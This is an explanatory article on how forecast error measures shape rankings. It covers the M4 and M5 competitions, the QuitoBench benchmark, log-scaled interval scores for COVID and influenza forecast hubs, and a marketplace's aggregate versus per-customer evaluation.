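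$$\left(\prod_{i} r_i^{\,n_i}\right)^{1/\sum_i n_i}$$

This differs from Armstrong and Collopy's GMRAE, which takes the geometric mean of ratios of single errors. Davydenko and Fildes compare two methods whose errors have the same variance. One makes normally distributed errors, and the other makes many small errors and a few very large ones. The two are equal on squared error, but the GMRAE is about 0.69 in favour of the second method, because a geometric mean gives a lot of weight to the many small errors and little to the few very large ones. Taking the MAE within each series first gives the large errors more weight. A single perfectly forecast series is still a problem for the geometric mean.

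The M4-competition of 2018, with 100,000 series, kept the sMAPE and added MASE. Its organisers averaged each measure over the series, divided each average by the same average for a seasonally adjusted naive forecast, and took the mean of the two ratios. A method with an sMAPE of 12% against the naive forecast's 15%, and a MASE of 1.8 against 2.0, would score (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85. Dividing after averaging avoids the problem of halved and doubled ratios, but a nearly flat series still has more weight in the MASE half of the score than a volatile one.

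## Walmart sales forecasts in the M5 competition

The M5, the fifth M-competition, needed a new error measure because the old ones did not suit its data. It was the first M-competition with intermittent series, in which sales are sporadic and many days have none. Walmart supplied daily unit sales from January 2011 to June 2016 for 3,049 products in ten stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin, with one series for each product in each store, or 30,490 in total. Kaggle, a website for data science contests, hosted the M5 from March to June 2020, and 5,507 teams forecast the final 28 days. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) is the organisers' description of the contest.

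MAPE is undefined on days without a sale, and skipping those days makes it misleading. If an item sells nothing on 60% of days and three units on the other 40%, a forecast of three every day gets a MAPE of 0%, although it predicts two and a half times the item's total sales.

### From squared errors to WRMSSE

The organisers scored each series with the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), which is MASE with squared errors in place of absolute ones. With $n$ training days and $h = 28$ test days,

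$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h} (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n} (y_t - y_{t-1})^2}}$$

The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) is the square root of a ratio. The numerator is the forecast's mean squared error on the test days. The denominator is the mean squared error on the training days of a naive forecast that repeats the previous day's sales, counted only from the item's first sale. Suppose an item's training sales are 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 3. Without the two leading zeros, the daily changes are −3, 0 and 3, and their squares average 6. If the item then sells 0, 3, 0 and 0 and the forecast is always 1, the squared errors are 1, 4, 1 and 1, which average 1.75. The RMSSE is √(1.75/6) = 0.54.

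Dropping the leading zeros matters because Walmart introduced many of the products partway through the period. Years of zeros before an item's launch would add days with no change, which would shrink the divisor and inflate the item's error.

The competition also tested the accuracy of forecasts for total sales. The organisers summed the item-store series by every combination of place and product group, which gave 42,840 series at 12 levels of aggregation.

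| Level | Sales added up for each | Number of series |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | whole data set | 1 |
| 2 | state | 3 |
| 3 | store | 10 |
| 4 | category (foods, hobbies, household) | 3 |
| 5 | department | 7 |
| 6 | category in a state | 9 |
| 7 | department in a state | 21 |
| 8 | category in a store | 30 |
| 9 | department in a store | 70 |
| 10 | product | 3,049 |
| 11 | product in a state | 9,147 |
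| 12 | product in a store | 30,490 |

Teams submitted forecasts for level 12 only, and the organisers summed them to get the other levels. The final score, the weighted RMSSE or WRMSSE, is a weighted sum over all the series:

$$\text{WRMSSE} = \sum_{i=1}^{42840} w_i \times \text{RMSSE}_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{12} \times \frac{\text{dollar sales of series } i}{\text{total dollar sales}}$$

The weights are based on dollar sales in the last 28 days of the training data. Sales at each of the twelve levels add up to the same total, so each level gets a twelfth of the weight.

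In a smaller example with two levels, a shop sells two products. One brings in 80% of the revenue and its forecast has an RMSSE of 0.9, while the other brings in 20% and its forecast has an RMSSE of 0.5. The forecast of their combined sales has an RMSSE of 0.6. The revenue-weighted RMSSE at the product level is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and the average of the two levels is (0.82 + 0.6)/2 = 0.71.

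The M5 gives its 12 levels equal weight, so the first nine have three quarters of the total weight even though they contain only 154 series. The other 42,686 series share the remaining quarter. Makridakis and colleagues say they saw no reason to favour one level because the competition was not about any particular business decision.

### Cheap and dear items

The revenue weights are meant to favour methods that accurately forecast high-revenue series. Between two items that sell equally often, the more expensive one has more weight. But the score doesn't measure error in dollars. Suppose a store sells 100 cans of soup a day at $1 and five toys a day at $40. The toys bring in $200 a day and the soup $100, so the toy series has twice the weight at level 12. If the RMSSE divisor, after the square root, is 20 for the soup and 4 for the toy, a forecast that misses by one unit every day has an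 RMSSE of 1/20 on the soup and 1/4 on the toy. With the weights, the toy's miss adds ten times as much to the score. But a toy costs 40 times as much as a can, so a dollar of error on the soup counts four times as much as a dollar of error on the toy.

Prices matter even less at the higher levels. Level 1 is the total number of units sold, so a can and a toy count equally, and its weight is one twelfth regardless of price. Cheap items that sell in large numbers dominate that total.

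An item that no store sold in the last 28 training days has no weight at levels 10 to 12, so errors in its forecasts affect a team's score only through the larger totals.

### The forecast that each measure rewards

The organisers chose squared errors over absolute ones because the sales data contain many zeros. The item in the earlier example sells nothing on 60% of days and three units on 40%, so its mean is 1.2 units a day. The table compares forecasting zero every day with forecasting the mean every day.

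| Forecast | MAE | WMAPE | RMSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.20 | 100% | 1.90 |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 120% | 1.47 |

A forecast of zero scores best on MAE and WMAPE, but it is useless to a shop that will sell about 120 units in the next 100 days. Forecasting the mean scores best on RMSE.

For a forecast $f$ between 0 and 3, the absolute error is $f$ on 60% of days and $3 - f$ on the rest, so MAE is $0.6f + 0.4(3 - f) = 1.2 + 0.2f$. Raising the forecast increases the error on more days than it reduces it, so the best forecast is zero. In general, raising a forecast lowers MAE until it reaches the median, because more than half of the possible outcomes lie above it until then. WMAPE and MASE are rescaled versions of MAE, so they have the same best forecast.

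The mean squared error is $0.6f^2 + 0.4(3 - f)^2$, which simplifies to $(f - 1.2)^2 + 2.16$. It is lowest when $f$ is 1.2. Squaring gives the three-unit misses on busy days enough weight to pull the forecast up to the mean.

Percentage errors favour an even lower forecast. Suppose an item will sell either 10 or 40 units, with equal probability. A forecast of 10 is right half the time and 75% off the other half, so its expected MAPE is 37.5%. A forecast of 25, the mean, is 150% too high if sales are 10 and 37.5% too low if they are 40, so its expected MAPE is 93.75%. Between 10 and 40, each extra unit in the forecast adds 3.75 percentage points to the expected MAPE. MAE is 15 for every forecast in that range, while RMSE is 21.2 for a forecast of 10 and 15 for a forecast of 25.

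MAPE weights each absolute error by one over the actual value, so the best forecast is a weighted median. Here the outcomes 10 and 40 are equally likely, with weights of 1/10 and 1/40. After rescaling, the outcome 10 has 80% of the weight and 40 has 20%, so the weighted median is 10.

Gneiting (2009) shows in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that only one family of scoring functions, the Bregman functions, makes the mean the best forecast. Squared error is the best-known member. No scoring function works for some quantities, including conditional value-at-risk, a measure of average loss in bad cases that banks and investors use. He advises evaluators either to announce the scoring function in advance or to tell forecasters which quantity to report, such as the mean or a particular quantile. Otherwise a team cannot know whether zero or 1.2 is the better answer.

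### Forecasts that have to add up

Because the competition has 12 levels of aggregation, it matters that medians, unlike means, usually don't add up. If a store stocks 100 of the items above, and their sales are independent, the median is zero for each item but about 120 for the store's total sales. A team that minimised MAE on every item would submit item forecasts that summed to zero.

Stephan Kolassa had already argued in a commentary on the M4-competition, *Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), that no forecast is best under every measure. In *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), he applied the point to forecasts that must add up. He took two items whose sales follow the same skewed gamma distribution with a mean of 2, and worked out the best forecast for each item and for their total.

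| Measure | Best forecast for one item | Sum for two items | Best forecast for the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| MAE | 1.678 | 3.356 | 3.672 |
| MAPE | 0.693 | 1.386 | 2.674 |

The last column assumes that the two items' sales are uncorrelated. If their correlation is 0.78, the best forecast of their total is 3.420 under MAE and 1.667 under MAPE. If the correlation is negative, the figures are 3.828 and 3.556. Under squared error, the best forecast is 4 whatever the correlation. Kolassa concludes that squared error is the only sensible choice for forecasts that have to add up, unless the distributions are symmetric. He notes that daily sales of one product in one store are not symmetrically distributed.

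WRMSSE takes a square root within each series before combining the series, so it is not a plain sum of squared errors. Over a long test period, forecasting a series' mean still minimizes its RMSSE. Because the means of lower-level series sum to the means of their totals, one set of forecasts that adds up can be best on all 42,840 series at once.

The mean isn't the right forecast for every purpose. A shop deciding how much to stock needs to know how high demand might go, for example the level that sales will stay below on 95% of days. Kolassa points out that these levels shouldn't be expected to add up across stores, and he would prefer forecasters to predict whole distributions. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend squared errors for series with many zeros. They also cite work on the M5 data in which simple methods could beat sophisticated machine learning models when the forecasts were used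 to decide stock levels, so a lower WRMSSE doesn't guarantee better stocking decisions.

### How stable the M5 ranking is

Only 415 teams (7.5%) beat the organisers' best benchmark, which forecast each item-store series by exponential smoothing (an average that gives recent days more weight) and added up the results. The five winners beat it by more than 20%. If each team had picked its most accurate submission, 672 would have beaten the benchmark. Makridakis and colleagues suspect that teams chose worse submissions because they relied on misleading validation results.

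Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, tested whether the teams would have finished in the same order on similar data. They split the 30,490 item-store series at random into two halves, ranked the leading teams on each half and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings. They repeated this for 76 splits, with several error measures, and averaged the correlations. In a second experiment, they kept all the series and compared the teams' rankings on the first 14 days of the test period with those on the last 14.

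The table gives some of their results. "Weighted MAE" uses the same revenue weights as WRMSSE. For RMSSE, MASE, WMAPE and sMAPE, the researchers averaged the errors within each of the 12 levels and then across levels, so that the totals kept a large influence. The last column compares each measure's ranking on the full data with the official WRMSSE ranking.

| Measure | Two halves of the items, top 5 teams | Two halves of the items, top 50 | Two halves of the test period, top 50 | Agreement with WRMSSE |
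| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WRMSSE | 0.29 | 0.56 | −0.14 | 1.00 |
| RMSSE | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| MASE | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| MAE | 0.74 | 0.64 | −0.18 | 0.79 |
| Weighted MAE | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| sMAPE | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| WMAPE | 0.83 | 0.88 | −0.07 | 0.54 |

Of the measures in the table, the official one was the least stable across items. Among the top five teams, whose order decided the prizes, the correlation between halves was only 0.29. A correlation over five teams is crude, since swapping two neighbours lowers it to 0.9, but 0.29 is far below that. Each half had only half the data, so the ranking on all the items is probably somewhat more stable than these correlations indicate.

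No measure gave a stable ranking over time, as all the correlations between the two fortnights were close to zero or negative. The second fortnight is further from the last training day, so some teams may have been better at short-range forecasts. At level 12 alone, however, the correlation for WRMSSE was 0.74, which suggests that the sums at higher levels cause much of the instability.

Splitting by items gives a similar result. Under WRMSSE, the correlation for the top 50 teams was 0.93 at each of the three product levels and between 0.60 and 0.80 at the nine levels above. With all the levels combined it was 0.56, lower than at any single level. The researchers infer that the best teams differ from level to level. When they instead pooled all 42,840 series with equal weight, the correlations for the scale-independent measures rose to between 0.96 and 1.00. That ranking is stable because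 the 154 large series have little effect on it, although the organisers had wanted them to count.

They also looked for a compromise that used only the top and bottom levels. Giving the top level about 5% of the weight reduced stability only slightly among the 50 leading teams. That would still make the top series about 1,500 times as important as an average item in one store.

Some teams, including those in second and fifth place, had multiplied their forecasts by a constant that they hoped would improve the score. In a further experiment, the researchers found the best multiplier for each team after the fact and ranked the teams again to see how much a single constant could change the ranking. The new WRMSSE ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the old one at the bottom level but 0.62 at the top level, where a good guess about overall sales could move a team up many places.

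### Stable and wrong

Hewamalage and colleagues remark that ranking models alphabetically would be perfectly stable and useless. Their results include a less obvious example. At the bottom level, sMAPE ranked the teams with a stability of 1.00, but the multiplier that minimised it was zero for every team, so each team would have improved its sMAPE by predicting no sales at all.

The researchers suggest the weighted MAE as a reasonable alternative to WRMSSE because it was more stable and can be read as an error in dollars. But it rewards forecasting the median, which is zero for many of these items, and this is why the organisers avoided absolute errors. The formula also multiplies each series' error in units by its revenue, not its price, so the result is not quite an error in dollars. If two items both cost $1 and one sells ten times as many, missing by five units is a $5 error on either,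 but the measure counts it ten times as heavily on the faster seller.

The choice of weights seems to have affected the order of the teams more than the choice between squared and absolute errors. The MASE and RMSSE rankings had a correlation of 0.93 when both used revenue weights, while the RMSSE rankings with and without revenue weights had a correlation of 0.73. The 0.93 figure probably understates the effect of squaring, because all the teams knew that WRMSSE would decide the prizes and had no reason to submit the near-zero forecasts that do well on absolute error.

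Hewamalage and colleagues think that the M5's broad findings, such as the success of methods based on decision trees, are likely to hold, but that its finer distinctions between teams are less reliable.

### QuitoBench: do MAE and MSE agree?

The results of a newer benchmark are more reassuring about squared and absolute errors, at least on the surface. Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *QUITOBENCH*, tested ten forecasting models on 1,290 series of traffic to applications at Alipay, the Chinese payment company. They selected the series so that strong and weak trends, strong and weak seasonal patterns, and easy and hard series were about equally common. Each model forecast every series in 18 set-ups, which varied in how much history the model saw and how far ahead it predicted.

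The study's main measure is MAE. To combine series of different sizes, it ranks the ten models on each series and averages the ranks. It then does the same with mean squared error (MSE), which gives the same ranks as RMSE on any one series. The Spearman correlation between the two overall rankings was 0.733, and across the 18 set-ups it averaged 0.847. The same model came first on both measures in 54.4% of the individual comparisons, compared with about 10% expected by chance with ten models.

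| Model | Type | Place by MAE | Place by MSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CrossFormer | trained on the benchmark's data | 1 | 1 |
| Chronos-2 | pretrained | 2 | 5 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | pretrained | 3 | 6 |
| PatchTST | trained on the benchmark's data | 4 | 2 |
| TiRex | pretrained | 5 | 7 |
| iTransformer | trained on the benchmark's data | 6 | 3 |
| TSMixer | trained on the benchmark's data | 7 | 4 |
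| DLinear | trained on the benchmark's data | 8 | 8 |
| Exponential smoothing | simple baseline | 9 | 9 |
| Seasonal naive forecast | simple baseline | 10 | 10 |

Xue and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on the metric, because the winner and the bottom three are the same under MAE and MSE and no model moves more than three places. That is enough for readers who only want to know whether CrossFormer is good or the simple baselines are bad, but it is little help in choosing among the other six models. The four models whose places don't change produce all of the positive correlation between the two rankings. Among the six in the middle, the correlation is −0.26.

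All three pretrained models, which forecast the series without any training on Alipay's data, fall in the ranking when the measure changes from MAE to MSE, and the three trained models in the middle of the table all rise above them. This matters because the benchmark is partly meant to help people decide when a large pretrained model is worth using. Chronos-2 looks like a good choice by MAE, where it ranks second, but four smaller models beat it by MSE. Xue and colleagues attribute the changes to squared error's sensitivity to large misses, but models that forecast something closer to the median than the mean would produce the same pattern.

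Agreement also varies with the kind of series. Among series with a strong trend, it was 0.976 for those with a weak seasonal pattern and high predictability, and 0.442 for those with a strong seasonal pattern and low predictability. The two lowest figures came from hard-to-predict series. This roughly fits the theory, because the mean and the median can only differ much when the outcome is uncertain. On data like Walmart's, with many zeros, the two measures could disagree more.

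CrossFormer comes first by average MSE rank, with TimesFM-2.5 sixth and TiRex seventh. Averaging the published MSE values over the eight groups instead puts TimesFM-2.5 first with 73.0, followed by TiRex with 73.6 and CrossFormer with 75.4. One group, series with a strong trend but little seasonal pattern or predictability, has MSE values in the hundreds, while those of the other groups are mostly below ten, so that group largely determines the average.

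## COVID-19 forecasts for large and small countries

Even when every series counts the same thing in the same unit, a few observations can dominate the average score. A large country can report a hundred times as many COVID-19 cases in a week as a small one, and any country reports far more at the peak of a wave than between waves. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) examined how this affects the ranking of forecasting models, and the effect of taking logarithms of the forecasts and actual values before scoring.

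The forecasts came from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly predictions of reported cases and deaths in 32 countries, one to four weeks ahead. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) describe the hub in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control set up the hub in 2021, and independent research teams chose which countries to forecast. The organisers added a baseline that repeats the last count and an ensemble that combines the teams' forecasts.

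Bosse and colleagues kept the seven models that covered all 32 countries on at least 46 dates. The forecasts are for 92 weeks between March 2021 and December 2022. They dropped about 13% of the actual values, mostly because the hub had marked them as anomalies. They also removed a few extremely inaccurate forecasts, less than 0.2% of any model's total, because they disproportionately affected the averages. They note that an ordinary evaluation should usually keep such forecasts.

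### The weighted interval score

Each forecast consists of 23 quantiles. The 90% quantile, for example, is the number that the forecaster gives the actual value a 90% chance of not exceeding. The hub scores these forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS), which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out for epidemics because some older scores require a complete probability distribution. With $K$ quantiles $q_\tau$ and an actual value $y$,

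$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\tau} 2 \times \left(\mathbf{1}(y \le q_\tau) - \tau\right) \times (q_\tau - y)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(y \le q_\tau)$ equals 1 if the actual value is at or below the quantile and 0 otherwise. Each term is the distance between a quantile and the actual value, multiplied by a weight that depends on which side of the quantile the actual value falls. For the 50% quantile, the median, the weight is 1 on both sides, so the WIS of a forecast with only a median equals its absolute error. For the 90% quantile, the weight is 0.2 if the actual value is below the quantile and 1.8 if it is above.

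Suppose a forecaster gives 60, 100 and 160 as the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, and 80 cases occur. The three terms are 4, 20 and 16, so the WIS is their average, 13.3, where lower is better. A forecaster who is certain of 100 cases gives 100 for all three quantiles. The terms are then 36, 20 and 4, and their average is 20, the same as the absolute error. If exactly 100 cases occur, the certain forecaster scores 0 and the cautious one 6.7. WIS therefore penalises forecasts that are overconfident or too cautious.

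WIS is a proper score, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. For example, raising the 90% quantile by one case adds 0.2 to the penalty if the actual value is lower and subtracts 1.8 if it is higher. These changes balance on average when the actual value is nine times as likely to be below the quantile as above it, which is the definition of the 90% quantile.

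### Why scores in raw counts follow the size of the outbreak

Suppose a forecaster knows the exact probability distribution of next week's cases, so nobody could do better. If the distribution is roughly normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected WIS is about $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$. In epidemics, the standard deviation usually grows with the expected number of cases. If it is 20% of the expected number, this forecaster scores about 11,300 in a country that expects 100,000 cases and about 113 in a country that expects 1,000. The average over the two countries would depend almost entirely on the score in the larger one.

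For the hub's forecasts of cases two weeks ahead, Bosse and colleagues estimated that WIS grows in proportion to the median forecast raised to the power 0.877, so a forecast ten times as high tends to have a score about 7.5 times as high. For deaths and the other horizons, the power ranged from 0.83 to 0.89.

Taking logarithms before scoring changes the perfect forecaster's expected score to about $(\sigma/\mu)/\sqrt{\pi}$, where $\mu$ is the expected number of cases, if the distribution is fairly narrow. With a standard deviation of 20% of the mean, that is 0.113 in both countries. In the hub's data, the logarithm overcorrected slightly, and scores for median forecasts of 10 cases were about twice as high as for forecasts of 100,000. With a square root instead, scores for the larger forecasts were still more than ten times as high as for the smaller ones.

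### What an error in logarithms measures

For a single prediction $\hat{y}$, the absolute error after taking natural logarithms is

$$|\log \hat{y} - \log y| = \left|\log \frac{\hat{y}}{y}\right| \approx \left|\frac{\hat{y}}{y} - 1\right| = \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{y}$$

The approximation holds because $\log x$ is close to $x - 1$ when $x$ is close to 1. The last expression is the percentage error that MAPE averages.

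| Forecast | Actual value | Error in cases | Percentage error | Error in logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 25% | 0.22 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 0.69 |

The error in the first row is 40 times as large as the one in the second row when measured in cases, but only about a third as large in logarithms. The last two rows show that forecasting half the actual value and forecasting double give the same error in logarithms, but percentage errors of 50% and 100%. Bosse and colleagues find that the error in logarithms is closest to the symmetric percentage error that sMAPE averages, and that the two stay close even when the forecast is off by a factor of two or three.

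The error also has a meaning specific to epidemics. An outbreak that starts at $y_0$ cases and grows at an average rate $r$ reaches $y_0 e^{rt}$ after time $t$. A forecast made from the same starting point implies its own growth rate $\hat{r}$, so

$$|\log \hat{y} - \log y| = |(\log y_0 + \hat{r}t) - (\log y_0 + rt)| = t\,|\hat{r} - r|$$

On a log scale, the starting count cancels, so the forecast error is the error in the growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast. Suppose a country has 1,000 cases this week and the true growth rate is 0.35 a week, which gives 2,014 cases in two weeks. A forecaster who assumes a rate of 0.25 predicts 1,649 and misses by 365. One who assumes 0.45 predicts 2,460 and misses by 446. Both got the growth rate wrong by 0.1 and have a log error of 0.2, but the error in raw counts is larger for the overestimate.

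### How the rankings changed

Bosse and colleagues ranked the models separately for each combination of country, date, horizon, and target (cases or deaths). The rankings on raw counts mostly matched those on log counts, although the agreement weakened at longer horizons. When they averaged over many forecasts, the models' relative scores differed considerably between the two scales.

Measuring error in logarithms instead of raw counts can change which model has the lower average error, even if it doesn't change which model is better in any single country. Suppose 80,000 cases occur in a large country and 1,000 in a small one. Model A forecasts 100,000 for the large country and gets the small one exactly right. Model B gets the large country exactly right and forecasts 500 for the small one. On either scale, B is better in the large country and A in the small one. In raw counts, A's average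 error is 10,000 and B's is 250, but in logarithms A's is 0.11 and B's is 0.35.

The choice of scale similarly changes how much different periods count within one country. In Germany in May 2022, the ensemble predicted further increases when cases were already falling, and these overshoots added a lot to its raw-count score. In July 2021 it missed the start of a rise, which hardly affected the raw-count score because case numbers were low. Scoring in logarithms reduced the weight of the missed peak and increased that of the missed upswing.

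The hub's ensemble ranked first on both scales, so the organisers' advice to rely on it holds for either one. Further down the ranking for cases, ILM-EKF did better on the log scale because its overpredictions counted for less. The baseline did worse, partly because its forecasts often gave substantial probability to zero cases. Intervals that reach down to zero are extremely wide in relative terms, and WIS penalises width.

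### The number added before the logarithm

Small countries report no deaths in some weeks, and zero has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every forecast and actual value. This offset, $a$, determines how much small counts matter. The table shows the error in logarithms for three misses under different offsets. The largest offset is ten times the median weekly case count in the hub's data.

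| Offset | 9 forecast, 0 occur | 500 forecast, 1,000 occur | 100,000 forecast, 80,000 occur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 9.11 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 101,630 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.10 |

With an offset of 0.001, an error of nine cases counts about 40 times as much as an error of 20,000. In the hub's data, this offset gave the smallest countries the largest weight for both cases and deaths. With an offset of 101,630, the logarithm is nearly linear over the range of the data, so the weights resemble those of raw counts.

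As a rule of thumb, the offset makes little difference to values more than five times its size and almost none to values more than 50 times its size. Bosse and colleagues suggest trying several offsets, plotting each country's average score, and choosing the one that weights countries in line with the evaluator's priorities. An offset of 10 would have reduced the penalty on the baseline. A paper that reports only "log-transformed WIS" omits the offset, which can greatly affect scores for small counts.

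### Which outbreaks should count for more

Bracher and colleagues consider it desirable to give large outbreaks more weight because they matter most for public health. If a health service prepares beds in proportion to the forecast, an error of 20,000 cases wastes or withholds far more care than an error of 500. On this view, a useful average should give more weight to large countries and peak weeks.

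One argument for using logarithms is that each forecast is a test of skill. Forecasting the growth rate may be as hard in a small country as in a large one, so it gives about as much evidence of how good a model is. Decision makers may also care especially about when low numbers start to rise, and failing to predict this adds little to the error in raw counts. An average error in raw counts over 32 countries is also a poor guide for a health ministry in a small country, because that country's results hardly affect the average.

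Log scores can give countries with only a few cases too much weight in the average, because chance produces large relative errors there. Bosse and colleagues recommend log scores as a complement to raw scores, and suggest that evaluators could combine the two with explicit weights. Reporting both seems right, since the choice between them depends on what the forecasts are for, and readers with different purposes can then use the same evaluation.

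### Dividing by a value observed later

WIS remains proper after taking logarithms because the evaluator fixes the transformation before anyone knows the outcome. Logarithms also preserve order, so the 90% quantile of the logarithms is the logarithm of the 90% quantile. The best forecast for any one country and week is therefore the same on both scales, and only its weight in the average changes.

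Dividing by the population or by the last count available at the time of the forecast is also safe. Bosse and colleagues warn against dividing by the value observed later, as MAPE does. This can make a score improper, which means forecasters can score better by reporting something they don't believe.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a wave continues, with 4,000 cases next week, and a 40% chance that it collapses, with 1,000 cases. The median forecast is 4,000.

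| Forecast | Expected MAPE | Expected MAE | Expected error in logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | 120% | 1,200 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 45% | 1,800 | 0.83 |

To minimise expected MAPE, the forecaster should predict that the wave will collapse, even though they think it is more likely to continue. MAPE favours low forecasts here, as in the M5 example, and in an epidemic low forecasts can falsely reassure people. The error in logarithms is close to the percentage error when forecasts are nearly right, but it does not favour low forecasts.

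WMAPE also divides by actual values, but it uses their total. In a pool of thousands of observations, one outcome barely changes the total, so the incentive to forecast low is negligible. It can matter if the evaluator calculates WMAPE for one country over a few weeks. If those weeks turn out to be a wave, the total is large, and dividing by it shrinks the errors of everyone who forecast too little.

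Taking the logarithm of a finished score, instead of scoring the logarithms of the data, makes the score improper. In a simulation, Bosse and colleagues drew outcomes from a distribution with a spread parameter of 1. Forecasters got the best expected logarithm of the score by claiming a spread of 0.9, so the evaluation rewarded overconfidence.

### What later forecasting hubs chose

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) moved to logarithms in its flu forecasting challenge, FluSight. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts of hospital admissions mainly in raw counts and repeated the analysis in logarithms with an offset of 1. The same five models led each season on both scales, and the paper reported no notable differences.

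The choice of scale mattered more for lower-ranked models. In 2022–23, a model from Johns Hopkins University ranked last of 18 on raw counts, with a WIS 1.88 times the baseline's. On logarithms it ranked sixth, with a score 0.82 times the baseline's. It beat the baseline on raw counts in only 31% of states and territories, so a few populous states can't explain its poor result. Large overshoots in the weeks with the most admissions would produce this pattern.

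CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* made the log-transformed WIS its main measure, to reduce the influence of differences in counts between states. The FluSight ensemble did better than 27 of the 28 models. CDC describes its relative scores as ratios of geometric means. A geometric mean averages the logarithms of the scores, so if CDC took it over individual forecasts, doing so may have brought back a little of the reward for overconfidence. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) also uses log-transformed scores for the seasons with forecasts of hospital admissions.

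Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, score the UK Health Security Agency's forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS) per head of population. This removes the effect of an area's size but still gives the peak weeks the most weight, which they intend because hospital managers have limited beds and staff. For officials who care more about the direction of an epidemic, they separately score the forecast probabilities that admissions will rise by at least 20% over two weeks, fall by at least 20%, or change by less than that.

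The two scores can rank the same forecasts differently. On WIS per head, the agency's national flu forecasts were 47% better than the three-model combinations it tested afterwards, but its flu forecasts were on average 22% worse on direction. Kennedy and colleagues asked the people who use the forecasts and found no consensus on whether absolute or relative accuracy mattered more.

Becker and colleagues, including two researchers from the log-scoring study, returned to the European hub's data in November 2026. They analysed five countries separately and divided each combination's WIS by that of a benchmark ensemble, but describe no log transformation. Dividing by the benchmark puts countries of different sizes on a common scale, but the weeks with the most cases still dominate each country's score.

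## A marketplace's sales forecasts, in total and per customer

A company that forecasts its customers' orders has to decide whether to add up the orders across customers before it calculates errors. In 2026, Md Rezwanul Islam and Wael Mohammed measured how much this decision can matter, using data from their employer, Field Nation, a marketplace where businesses buy services. They kept the data, the period and the forecast horizon fixed and changed only how they evaluated the forecasts.

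The data cover 1,887 business customers over 67 months. Islam and Mohammed compared 24 forecasting methods and one textbook reference. Six of the methods are pretrained models, which learn from large collections of other time series, and five of them can forecast a new series without further training. At dates three months apart, each method forecast the following six months.

One of the 24 is the method Field Nation was already using, which takes the value from a year earlier and scales it by recent growth. Business software has long offered the same method. Oracle's *Method 2* compares recent sales with those in the same months of the previous year and adjusts last year's figures by the percentage change. If a customer ordered 10 jobs last July and its spring orders rose from 20 last year to 22 this year, the forecast for this July is 11.

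| What they scored | Measure | Place of the firm's method | Methods significantly better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The market total | WMAPE | 2nd of 19 | 0 |
| Each customer | Mean RMSSE | 23rd of 25 | 19 |

RMSSE is the squared-error score from the M5 forecasting competition. Here its divisor is the error of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from a year earlier. The first row alone would support keeping the firm's method, while the second alone would support replacing it.

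### Checking the other differences

The two rows differ in forecast level and in the measures used, and the first row leaves out six methods. Islam and Mohammed changed these three things one at a time.

A method's rank depends partly on which other methods are in the table. In *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, Sikder and Pillutla (2026) replayed the history of four public forecasting leaderboards. Under rules that rank each entry against the others, they found 43 cases in which two top-ten entries swapped places because someone else had submitted a model. Islam and Mohammed therefore compared the same methods on the same forecast dates at both levels, and the reversal remained.

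Next they scored the market total with RMSSE instead of WMAPE, and the firm's method moved up from second to first. WMAPE and MAE rank methods identically on a single series, so this rise, which is the opposite of the fall that needs explaining, mostly reflects squaring the errors.

The remaining possible explanation is the weighting. A mean RMSSE gives a customer with three orders a month the same weight as one with three thousand. When Islam and Mohammed weighted customers by volume, the firm's method rose from 23rd to 20th, which is still near the bottom. Equal weighting therefore explains about three of the 21 places it lost.

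### How customers' swings cancel

The rest of the fall comes from adding up the customers before measuring the error. Suppose two customers each averaged 25 orders a month last year and the market grows by 10%. The firm's method forecasts the orders from the same month last year plus 10%. A smoother method forecasts each customer's average.

| | Same month last year | Actual value | Firm's method | Its error | Smoother method | Its error |
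| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer A | 40 | 10 | 44 | −34 | 25 | −15 |
| Customer B | 10 | 45 | 11 | +34 | 25 | +20 |
| Total | 50 | 55 | 55 | 0 | 50 | +5 |

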